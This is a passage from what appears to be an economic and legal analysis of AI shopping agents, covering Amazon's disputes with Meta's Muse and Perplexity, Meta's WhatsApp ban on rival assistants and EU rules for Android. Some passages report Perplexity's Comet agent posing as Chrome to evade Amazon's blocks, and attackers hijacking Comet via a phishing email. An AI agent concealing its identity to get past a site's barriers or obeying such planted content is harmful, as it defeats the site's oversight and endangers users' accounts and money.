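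Most ChatGPT users don't have a dot. OpenAI first offered dots only on expensive plans, and Altman says in Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) that this was partly because of the computation they require. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan and the wallet to Plus users in the United States. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), or about one for every twelve weekly users. The audience for agents that can buy things is therefore much smaller than ChatGPT's.

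### What advertising adds

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. The labelled advertisements appear below the answer, and OpenAI assured the Autorité that they don't affect it. If that is right, the ranking within the answer is unchanged, and OpenAI sells places only in a second list below it.

This still changes OpenAI's incentives. A shop that ChatGPT already recommends has less reason to advertise than one it leaves out, so OpenAI can make money by leaving shops out. It would lose users if its recommendations became visibly worse, and there is no public evidence that it has left out a shop for this reason. But users can't easily tell whether a shop was left out for commercial reasons.

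Advertising also lets OpenAI charge shops without processing their sales. It may bring in more than commission would, because advertisers compete for a few places below an answer, and in the earlier bargaining example the agent earned most when shops bid against one another.

Labels work only if a person reads them. When a dot compares shops in the background, its user may see only the purchase awaiting approval. If OpenAI ever sold influence over the dot's choice, a label beside the original offers would do little to warn the user.

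### Whether the audience gave OpenAI control

Instant Checkout may have come too early. SureBright (2026) quotes Danker calling the version then in ChatGPT the "most rudimentary" form and "a very temporary moment in time". It sold one item at a time from a few shops, so its low sales are weak evidence of what a finished product could achieve.

On the other hand, people already used ChatGPT to research products and then bought them elsewhere. A better basket wouldn't necessarily change that habit while the merchant's page was one click away. The wallet removes some of the old checkout's technical limits but leaves shoppers free to buy directly from merchants, so its conversion figures would help to separate the two explanations.

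Timing probably explains much of the poor uptake, but it doesn't explain why Walmart could drop OpenAI's checkout and stay in ChatGPT with its own assistant. ChatGPT's huge audience attracted well-known shops, but OpenAI needed those shops to make its recommendations useful and couldn't make them accept a checkout through which they sold less.

OpenAI clearly meets one of the four conditions for control, the ability to steer choices. Users can easily bypass ChatGPT when paying, but less easily when choosing, since a person who clicks through to Walmart has already seen ChatGPT's shortlist. Small shops selling similar boots are interchangeable suppliers, but Walmart and the only airline on a route are not. Other firms can also cut off OpenAI's agents, because websites can block them and the wallet depends on the card networks.

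OpenAI therefore has the most power over small suppliers that need ChatGPT to be found. If OpenAI charged a commission on wallet purchases, and large shops paid it and still let the agents in, that would suggest its power extends to them too. Walmart did not need to accept such terms in March 2026.

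## Amazon's refusal to admit outside shopping agents

Walmart dropped ChatGPT's checkout but stayed in ChatGPT. Amazon has gone further by barring most outside shopping agents from its store, which makes it the clearest case of a supplier strong enough to refuse an orchestrator.

### The block on Muse

In September 2026, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States. It can check its user's email, manage a calendar, book a table or buy things. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up by October, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said shopping is its top use.

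Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, Meta's AI agent, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. People who sent the agent to Amazon saw a popup, quoted in Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026): "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, that Meta had never said Muse would enter the store, and that the agent appeared to capture and store customers' login details. It also accused Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so that people saw product selections that didn't reflect their shopping history. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to a food delivery app and said such services should respect whether a business chooses to take part.

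Meta didn't answer reporters' questions about the block. In its launch announcement, it had said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because Meta keeps them in secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. This is compatible with Amazon's account, since Meta can hold a password that its model never reads, though TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) treats the two as partly at odds. Amazon objects to Meta holding the password at all, and Meta's statement doesn't address that objection or the complaint that Muse hides what it is.

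By late November the two companies had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to the store. Herrera's sources say that search results and advertising are major points in the talks, and that both chief executives would probably have to approve a deal. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that buying through outside agents was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". In November he said Amazon might admit them in return for a "fair exchange of value".

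Amazon keeps out Muse, and TechSpot reports that it is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describes a milder step. Amazon changed its robots.txt file, a public notice that lists the pages bots should avoid, to exclude two ChatGPT bots, one that fetches live pages for its answers and one that supplies its search engine. The notice isn't legally binding, and bots can ignore it.

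Amazon does work with an outside agent on the seller side of its marketplace. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced a plugin for Anthropic's Claude, still in beta, that lets merchants access their Amazon data and get sales advice inside Claude. The plugin helps merchants run their Amazon business and doesn't come between Amazon and its shoppers.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

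Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, a much smaller AI company, began two years earlier. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which made returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

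Perplexity then released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that shops through the customer's own Amazon account. By August 2025 Amazon had noticed the Assistant in its store, identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet that got around it. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a distinctive *user-agent string*, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Such a string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

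Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal act lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information from it and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

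In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply until the case is decided. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. On this reasoning, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even when it had the customer's. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, but stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect.

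The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. Its decision depended on how Comet communicates, which Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant sends pictures of those pages to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. The clearest account of this process is the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organisations supporting Perplexity. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' association, filed a brief for Amazon.

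The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. They wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by the lawyer McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent.

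The ruling gives agents only limited protection. The judges were predicting who would probably win, based on an early record, and they considered only the two hacking statutes. They left open claims under contract and tort law, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that an agent faces greater legal risk if its maker's servers contact a website directly.

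That could matter a lot for Muse, which runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud. OpenAI's dots also have their own cloud computers. An agent needs one to keep working while its user's laptop is closed, so the ruling may give the least protection to the most useful personal agents.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The judges had limited their decision to the facts before them, so new evidence about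 how Comet works could change the outcome.

Contract law is difficult for Amazon to use in practice because the people who accepted its terms of service are its customers, and suing them or closing their accounts would cost it sales. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could bring its claims against the customer instead, if the customer is the one accessing Amazon.

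### May a platform refuse its customer's agent?

No court has required Amazon to admit an agent. The Ninth Circuit ruled out one means of keeping agents out but did not restrict technical barriers, so in practice a website can refuse any agent it can recognise. In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, the lawyers Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise retailers to strengthen both their terms and their bot detection.

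Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who ought to have that power, and use Amazon's dispute with Perplexity as one of their two main examples. They define a *delegation right* as an account holder's right to have an automated agent do what the account holder may already do by hand. The agent acts in the account holder's name, and the account holder can withdraw permission at any time. The right doesn't let anyone scrape a site, defeat its security or demand a special interface. It differs from the right to take one's data elsewhere, since a shop could let customers download their order history and still forbid their agents to place an order.

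The three parties in their model are a user, an agent's maker and a platform. Each invests before they bargain. The user sets up instructions, the maker adapts the agent to the site, and the platform works on things like fraud prevention. Contracts can't specify these efforts in advance, so the parties divide the benefits afterwards, and whoever would lose least by walking away gets more. Zhang and Xu divide the benefits by the *Shapley value*, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join.

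To illustrate the effect on investment with invented numbers, suppose an agent's maker can spend $5 million adapting its agent to a shopping site, and the result is worth $12 million to the three parties together. If the platform may refuse the agent, nobody gains until all three agree, so they split the value equally and each gets $4 million. The maker would lose $1 million, so it doesn't invest, even though the project is worth $7 million more than it costs. This is the hold-up problem again, but here the supplier has power over the orchestrator.

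Now suppose the user has a protected right to delegate, and the user and the agent's maker could gain $9 million without the platform's cooperation. The platform adds $3 million if it joins last, which it does in a third of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Its share falls to $1 million. The user and the maker get $5.5 million each, and the maker now invests.

Giving users full control creates a different problem, because some of the harm from a careless agent falls on other people. If a security check costs an agent's maker $2 million and prevents $3 million of damage, but the maker would bear only $1 million of that damage, it has no financial reason to run the check. Zhang and Xu therefore propose *certified delegation*. A platform could exclude agents that failed to meet verifiable standards for authorisation, security, data use and record-keeping, but it couldn't refuse the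 others merely for being automated.

Zhang and Xu recommend different rules for different cases. A shopping agent mostly saves its user time, which favours delegation. An agent in a messaging account reads what other people wrote, and those people never agreed to it, so the platform has a better reason to refuse. Zhang and Xu also ran simulations in which certification did better than either extreme, but they present the simulations as illustrations and didn't estimate any of the numbers from Amazon's business.

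The proposal would depend heavily on who wrote the standards. If Amazon did, it could set a test that no rival agent would pass. Using the numbers above, a delegation right would cost the platform $3 million, half of which would go to the agent's maker. If the maker is Meta, the law would take bargaining power from one aggregator and give part of it to another.

### Security and advertising

Amazon's security concerns are legitimate. An agent in a customer's account can see addresses and past orders and can spend money. Kaba's letter cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data, and that Comet followed an obvious phishing email to a malicious site and asked its user for banking details. Retailers also look for unusual behaviour to spot stolen accounts, which is harder when software poses as an ordinary Chrome user.

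But Cooley reports that the appeals judges found Amazon's cybersecurity arguments unconvincing and its other evidence of harm weak and abstract. That evidence included the claim that Comet might not choose the best price or product. Kaba had also complained that Comet didn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery. These may be real defects, but a customer who dislikes them can stop using the agent.

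Advertising gives Amazon a strong commercial reason to refuse. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product could skip the sponsored listings. Herrera cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley estimate that agents could handle 10% to 20% of US online shopping by 2030. If agents handled that share of Amazon's sales and its advertising revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $7 billion to $14 billion a year at today's level. This is a crude upper estimate, because agents could also show advertisements and some of Amazon's advertising is unrelated to shopping searches.

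Amazon also has its own assistant to protect. Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*. A customer who asks Alexa for a kettle stays within Amazon's own ranking, but might buy it from another shop if they asked Muse instead.

Amazon's conduct suggests that its commercial reasons weigh more. It told ChatGPT's page-fetching and search programs to stay off its site, although fetching a public page doesn't require a customer's password. Advertising and search results are major issues in its talks with Meta, and Jassy's "fair exchange of value" sounds like a price for access. If security were its only objection, Amazon could publish a standard and admit any agent that met it. The security concerns could still be valid, and Amazon could sincerely hold both kinds of reason.

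Either motive could lead Amazon to demand that agents identify themselves. Amazon can reasonably ask for this, because a site needs to know which visitors are agents to check them for fraud or limit what they may do. But identification also lets Amazon block them. As long as agents that identify themselves are blocked and disguised ones get in, makers have a reason to disguise their agents, which leaves customers less safe. Certified delegation would remove that reason, since an agent that identified itself and passed the test could stay.

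### Why smaller shops let agents in

Shopify welcomed Muse while Amazon was blocking it (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Shopify earns more when its merchants sell more, whoever sends the customer. Many of those merchants are small and need help being found. Walmart, which doesn't need that help, entered ChatGPT but used its own assistant there.

Travel companies have split as well. The booking site Expedia joined ChatGPT early, but United Airlines has said it will block agents from buying tickets. An agent can switch to another booking site that sells the same rooms, but it has no substitute for the only airline on a route.

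The earlier bargaining example explains these differences if it also includes lost advertising. Let m be what the shop earns on a sale when the customer comes directly, including advertising, and a the advertising income that disappears when an agent does the shopping. As before, b is the share of sales the shop would keep without the agent, and l is what the agent loses per sale if the shop is missing. The deal is worth (1 − b)m − a + l to the two sides together. If that is positive and they split it equally, the shop pays the agent a fee of

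f = ((1 − b)m − a − l) / 2

The table applies this to invented cases, all with m = $10.

| Case | b | a | l | Joint gain per sale | Fee the shop pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known shop | 0.1 | $0 | $0 | $9.00 | $4.50 |
| Amazon, if the agent's users hardly miss it | 0.95 | $2 | $1 | −$0.50 | No deal |
| Amazon, if the agent's users miss it more | 0.95 | $2 | $3 | $1.50 | −$2.25 |
| Amazon, if the agent shows its advertisements | 0.95 | $0 | $1 | $1.50 | −$0.25 |

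The little-known shop has no advertising income to lose, so its fee is the same as before. Amazon would sell almost as much without the agent, and it would lose advertising income on every sale the agent made. When the agent's users would hardly miss Amazon, no fee satisfies both sides, and it makes sense for Amazon to block even a perfectly secure agent.

A deal becomes possible if the agent's users start to leave because they can't shop at Amazon, or if the agent agrees to show Amazon's advertisements. In both cases the agent pays Amazon. This fits what the two companies are reportedly discussing, although the real values of b, a and l aren't public. Amazon's position could also weaken. If people started most of their shopping in Muse and accepted whichever shop it offered, b would fall, and Amazon's position would become more like that of the little-known shop.

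Negotiating also costs money, whatever the fee per sale. Amazon may find it worth the time of its lawyers, engineers and chief executive to negotiate over an agent that 10 million people have set up within weeks, but it is unlikely to do so for a start-up with a few thousand users. If Amazon admits agents only through private deals, its refusal could protect Meta and OpenAI from smaller competitors.

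## Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta, which offers its own assistant, Meta AI, barred competing assistants from its messaging app, WhatsApp. The ban denied them a way to reach users, rather than entry to a shop as in Amazon's case. Amazon later shut out Meta's own agent, Muse. The WhatsApp dispute tests the condition that no other layer can cut an orchestrator off.

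### An assistant among the contacts

Companies use the WhatsApp Business API to connect their software to WhatsApp and exchange messages with customers. An airline might use it to answer questions about a booking. AI companies used it to offer general-purpose assistants that people could add to their contacts. The user typed a question, WhatsApp passed it to the AI company's computers, and the answer appeared in the chat. People could use ChatGPT this way without installing its app or creating an account.

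The fullest public evidence comes from a decision by the Italian Competition Authority (2025), which questioned Meta and three of the AI companies. Meta had encouraged developers to build chatbots for WhatsApp since 2022 and at first charged for the conversations. Elcano, the Spanish company behind the assistant Luzia, said it paid Meta about $5,000 a month after Luzia's launch in April 2023, and that its payments passed $1 million little more than a year later. In November 2024 Meta made service messages, which answer customers, free for all businesses, and said explicitly that this included conversations with AI.

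Meta added Meta AI to WhatsApp in March 2025. Meta gave the assistant an icon on the main screen and a place in the search bar, so users didn't have to add it as a contact.

### What the new terms prohibited

On 15 October 2025 Meta added a section on "AI Providers" to the terms for WhatsApp's business interface. It barred AI companies from using the interface to offer an assistant if the AI was the main product rather than an aid to some other business. A restaurant could still take orders with a chatbot. Meta would decide "in its sole discretion" whether AI was a company's main product. The ban applied immediately to newcomers, while assistants already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to leave.

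It covered large companies' assistants, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, and smaller ones including Luzia, Poke, Zapia, Puch AI and Ira. ChatGPT had joined in December 2024. OpenAI told the Italian authority that tens of millions of people had used it there, a few million of them in a typical week. Average use was highest in Italy, with somewhere between 500,000 and 1 million weekly users. (The authority published ranges to protect business secrets.)

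### Eight accounts and a strained system

Meta said it had designed the interface for businesses to talk to their customers, not for general-purpose chatbots. It argued that the chatbots' unplanned traffic had caused disruptions even at low levels of use and would grow. The published decision leaves out Meta's supporting details, so outsiders can't check how serious the disruptions were.

OpenAI replied that its own computers did the AI work and that a chatbot's message cost WhatsApp no more to carry than any other. It added that its few million weekly users were a tiny share of WhatsApp's more than 2 billion. User numbers are a weak measure of the strain, because people may send a chatbot many more messages than they send an airline, and the strain would fall on the business interface rather than on WhatsApp as a whole. But OpenAI had also offered to supply staff and money. According to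 OpenAI, Meta answered that the issue was strategic priorities.

Elcano had asked Meta to exempt at least some kinds of message, without success. Interaction, the Californian start-up behind Poke, said Meta was already receiving payment for Poke's messages because they belonged to a category for which it still charged.

Meta also argued that the ban affected hardly anyone, since it applied to fewer than ten of about 600,000 European business accounts using the interface, or 0.0013%. But those accounts, about eight in all, included assistants with very many users. The small number also weakens the case for a complete ban, since Meta could have set traffic limits for eight customers.

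### From Rome to Brussels

In July 2025, before the terms changed, Italy's competition authority opened a case over the prominent place Meta gave its own assistant in WhatsApp. In November it expanded the case to cover the new terms. Its theory of harm was that Meta was using its dominance in messaging to gain an advantage in the market for AI assistants. The authority estimated that WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger together had 60% to 70% of the EU market for consumer messaging apps, measured by monthly users.

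On 24 December the authority announced that Meta had to suspend the terms (*A576*, 2025). The order covered the terms' effects in Italy. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025).

The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. GDN Online reports that the French start-up Agentik, a Spanish rival and the maker of Poke had complained. The Commission sent Meta formal charges on 9 February 2026, and on 4 March Meta said it would readmit the assistants for a fee. In April the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and extended its case to Italy (*Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). In May Meta offered a month's free access, according to Hancock's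 *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

The Commission rejected that too. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025, including free access. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) lists the penalties for not complying as a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties.

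### Why the regulators acted before finishing

*Interim measures* are temporary orders a regulator makes during an investigation. The Commission must show that a company has, at first sight, broken competition law, and that waiting risks serious and irreparable harm to competition. It has made only one such order before under its current rules, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, attributes the Commission's reluctance to the belief that the legal test is hard to meet.

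The regulators feared that a normal investigation would end after users had settled on an assistant. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) cited consumers' reluctance to change their habits as its reason for acting urgently. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, recalled past slow action against technology companies and warned that "the market could have tipped" by the time the Commission reached a final decision (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

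Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had given investors a similar reason in April 2025, in remarks that the Italian decision quotes. He doubted that people would use several agents for exactly the same things, and he expected an assistant's memory of past conversations to set it apart from competitors. If he is right, users whom Meta AI gained during a long investigation would be hard for rivals to win back, even if Meta lost the case.

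Even under the fast procedure, the ban or the fee stayed in place for nearly five months after the January deadline. The order will last until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest. The law firm Steptoe noted in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that the compliance deadline had passed without public confirmation that Meta had restored access.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, as its lawyers, Slaughter and May, confirm. A precedent favours Meta. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, but a court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning, and the Commission later withdrew them. On 20 October 2026 the Commission published its full decision against Meta, which rejects Meta's arguments on technical pressure, the need for WhatsApp and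 the fee, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

### Can an assistant do without WhatsApp?

Meta told the Italian authority that WhatsApp was just one app on a phone and that users could easily download another chatbot. The best example for Meta's argument is ChatGPT, which became the most popular assistant through its own website and app. ChatGPT did not join WhatsApp until two years after launching, and found only a small part of its audience there. Gemini, Claude and Grok never joined, so two of the three leading firms have never needed WhatsApp.

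But some of the alternatives Meta listed, such as preinstallation on phones and computers, are open only to large companies. Elcano objected that an independent company has no widely used product of its own through which to distribute its assistant, so Gemini's success is weak evidence about Luzia's chances.

The evidence on individual users also favours the complainants. OpenAI said that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that almost all of them used it nowhere else. When OpenAI encouraged them to switch to the ChatGPT app before the ban took effect, only a tiny share did. OpenAI had good reason to stress this because it wanted the authority to intervene. But an internal document from June 2025, four months before Meta changed its terms, listed "Counter Meta's distribution advantage with Whatsapp" among the reasons for being on WhatsApp.

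When Luzia tried to move its WhatsApp users to its own app in 2024, its total monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. Elcano, the company behind Luzia, expected the ban to be worse. It thought a quarter to a half of Luzia's WhatsApp users would follow it elsewhere at best, and no more than a fifth at worst. Meta replied that people already used Luzia mainly in its own app. That may well be true, but it would not make the remaining WhatsApp users any easier to move.

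A company that can attract people to its own app therefore seems able to bypass WhatsApp easily, although people who will message a contact but won't install anything seem hard to reach without it. Losing those people slows ChatGPT's growth somewhat, but it could ruin a start-up like Interaction, which built Poke to work inside messaging apps and relied mainly on WhatsApp in Europe.

Meta AI's usage figures also cast some doubt on how much an assistant gains from being the default. In November 2025, Meta AI had between 500,000 and 1 million daily users on WhatsApp in Italy, where WhatsApp had 30 to 60 million monthly users. That is a share of at most about 3%, although comparing daily users with monthly users makes the share look smaller. Meta said the trend was downward. A preinstalled assistant with no rivals on WhatsApp might do better, but these figures don't suggest that WhatsApp's users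 were about to adopt Meta AI in large numbers.

The law may not require WhatsApp to be indispensable. In a 2025 case about Google's in-car software, Android Auto, the EU's highest court dropped that requirement for platforms that a company built for others to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that Meta's terms probably break the law on that basis alone. Steptoe accepts that withdrawing access is easier to challenge than never granting it, but expects the main case to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp's interface. If Steptoe is right, Meta's strongest argument will be that ChatGPT has succeeded outside WhatsApp.

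In Steptoe's view, the Commission used general competition law because the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest platforms, has no obligation that fits the case. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that the Commission did use that act a month later to open Android to rival assistants.

### When a fee works like a ban

A regulator can easily identify a written ban by reading the contract. A fee excludes competitors only if they can't afford it, so the regulator has to know something about their revenue and costs. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Ribera said Meta's fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" without giving details. Charging doesn't in itself exclude competitors. Luzia, for example, grew quickly on WhatsApp while Elcano was paying for its conversations.

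An example with invented numbers shows why a channel owner with its own assistant may charge more for access than a rival would pay. Suppose the developer of an outside assistant earns $1 a month from each WhatsApp user and would keep 20% of those users if Meta shut the assistant out. Access is then worth up to $0.80 a month per user to the developer. Suppose also that half of the lost users, or 40% of the original number, would switch to Meta AI, and that each would be worth $3 a month to Meta. Meta would then gain 0.4 × $3 = $1.20 a month per original user by shutting the assistant out. If carrying the messages costs Meta $0.05 per user, it will want at least $1.25 for access, which is more than the developer would pay.

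An owner of WhatsApp that had no assistant would accept anything above $0.05, so the two sides could easily agree. Meta's ownership of a competing assistant removes that deal. This could happen even if Meta didn't intend its fee as a disguised ban, because a fee that only compensated Meta for the users Meta AI would otherwise gain could be enough to drive the rival away. A regulator could look for this by comparing the fee with the cost of carrying the messages, or by asking whether Meta AI could make money if it paid the same fee. Such a payment by Meta AI would only move money within Meta.

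A fee also affects rivals unequally, unlike Meta's ban, which removed both ChatGPT and Luzia. OpenAI might pay a high fee for years to reach new users, but a start-up would have to leave. Paid access could therefore look like competition while protecting the two largest assistants on WhatsApp from smaller ones. A single free month does little to help, since few companies would build an audience there if they had to pay the fee afterwards.

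Meta called the June order "regulatory overreach" and said it made European companies, which pay for WhatsApp's business services, subsidise OpenAI. Meta has a point, because OpenAI hardly needs free access and the order is so rigid that Meta may be unable to charge even for the cost of the traffic until 2029. But Meta itself chose to make these messages free in 2024, and by restoring that price the Commission avoided working out a fair fee while assistants were losing their users.

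Even with free access, rival assistants aren't on equal terms with Meta AI. Under the restored rules, ChatGPT and Luzia can return as contacts that users have to find and add, while the order leaves Meta AI in the search bar.

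## Phone operating systems and app stores: Android and the iPhone

An assistant that can do without WhatsApp still has to reach people on their phones. Google and Apple make the operating systems of nearly all phones in Europe and America. Each company has its own assistant and decides what other firms' assistants may do on the device. ChatGPT gained its audience as an ordinary app, which needs little more than a text box and an internet connection. A personal agent that reads messages, watches for flight changes and orders taxis needs much more access to the phone.

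### What an agent needs from the phone

A phone has to listen all the time to respond to a wake word such as "Hey Google". A small low-power chip compares the sound from the microphone with a stored pattern, called a sound model, and wakes the main processor when the two match. The owner of the operating system decides which assistants' sound models the chip will store. An assistant without a stored model would have to keep the main processor running, which drains the battery, or rely on the user to open its app.

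An agent also needs context. If a friend's message suggests a restaurant, the agent can offer to book a table only if it can read the message. Phones run each app in a *sandbox*, a closed space that stops the app from reading other apps' data. This protects people from malicious apps, but it also means an assistant can see what is on the screen only if the operating system lets it.

Phones pause most apps that aren't on the screen, to save power. An agent that runs on the phone and takes ten minutes to compare offers will therefore stop when its user switches to another app, unless the operating system exempts it.

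Agents can act inside other apps in two ways. They can call functions that an app's developer has published, such as "send a message". Android supports this through App Functions. If an app offers no suitable function, an agent can operate it as a person would. Android's Computer Control opens the app in a separate virtual window, reads its contents and imitates taps while the user does something else. The operating system can withhold either method from a third-party assistant.

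Finally, the default assistant opens when the user holds down the home button. Users have to find, install and open any other assistant. The owner of the operating system can give the default position to its own assistant, sell that position, or reserve the other features for the default assistant.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says that many of these features on Android are available almost exclusively to Gemini. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* replies that outside assistants already use Android's capabilities safely and that phone makers help vet them. But the deepest access requires a partnership with a phone maker, and a start-up may struggle to get one.

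### Eleven features of Android

Android has 60% of EU mobile users, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. In a decision on 16 July 2026, the Commission specified what this means for AI services. The decision binds Google but includes no accusation that it broke the law, so it carries no fine. If Google ignored the decision, the Commission could open a separate case, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

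| Feature | What it lets an assistant do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Always-on wake word | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data on the phone that apps and the user have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make unprompted suggestions, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
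| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Call functions that apps offer, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a background window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Built-in models | Use the AI models that come with Android, on equal terms with Google's services | No |
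| Own on-device models | Install and run its own models with the same access to the hardware | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

The Commission's April draft listed thirteen features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, counts twelve in the final version and treats "proactive suggestions" as dropped. The Commission's explanation includes such suggestions under context-aware intelligence, and access to Google's apps under structured integration, so the Commission seems to have merged both features into others rather than dropped them.

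Google has to open the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The later change could matter most to suppliers, which often depend on a single agent to reach a given customer. If travellers could ask a second agent the same question just by saying a different name, more of them might compare the answers.

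The new access must work on every manufacturer's Android phones, and Google can't limit it to the default assistant or hide it in awkward settings. When Google adds a function to any of the eleven features, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini.

The decision puts few limits on default placement. Phone makers may still preinstall apps, choose the defaults on a new phone and sell those positions. Samsung phone users will be able to call up ChatGPT by saying its name, but they will have to install it first, while Gemini may already be there. Companies that have a well-known assistant and do their own marketing will overcome this disadvantage more easily than small ones.

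Suppliers also keep some control. Under structured integration, an app's developer chooses which functions to offer. Screen automation requires the user's consent, but a shop that doesn't want agents using its app could try to detect them, much as Amazon does on its website.

### Who certifies a rival

Google may restrict five of the features to assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. These include most of what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot, such as searching a user's data and acting inside apps. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Independent bodies can also certify assistants, and Google may not add commercial requirements.

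Wolters Kluwer's commentary argues that this gives Google back some of the control the Commission meant to remove. The criteria include being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which no simple test can establish. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users, but the decision doesn't say how strong that evidence must be.

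The Commission was stricter with Apple in its March 2025 decision on how iPhones work with other firms' connected devices. It held that a platform's owner couldn't exclude outsiders merely because it didn't trust them, since nobody else can verify a judgment about trust. The commentary gives two explanations for the change. The more likely one is that the Commission considers agents riskier than connected devices, which seems reasonable because an agent can spend its user's money.

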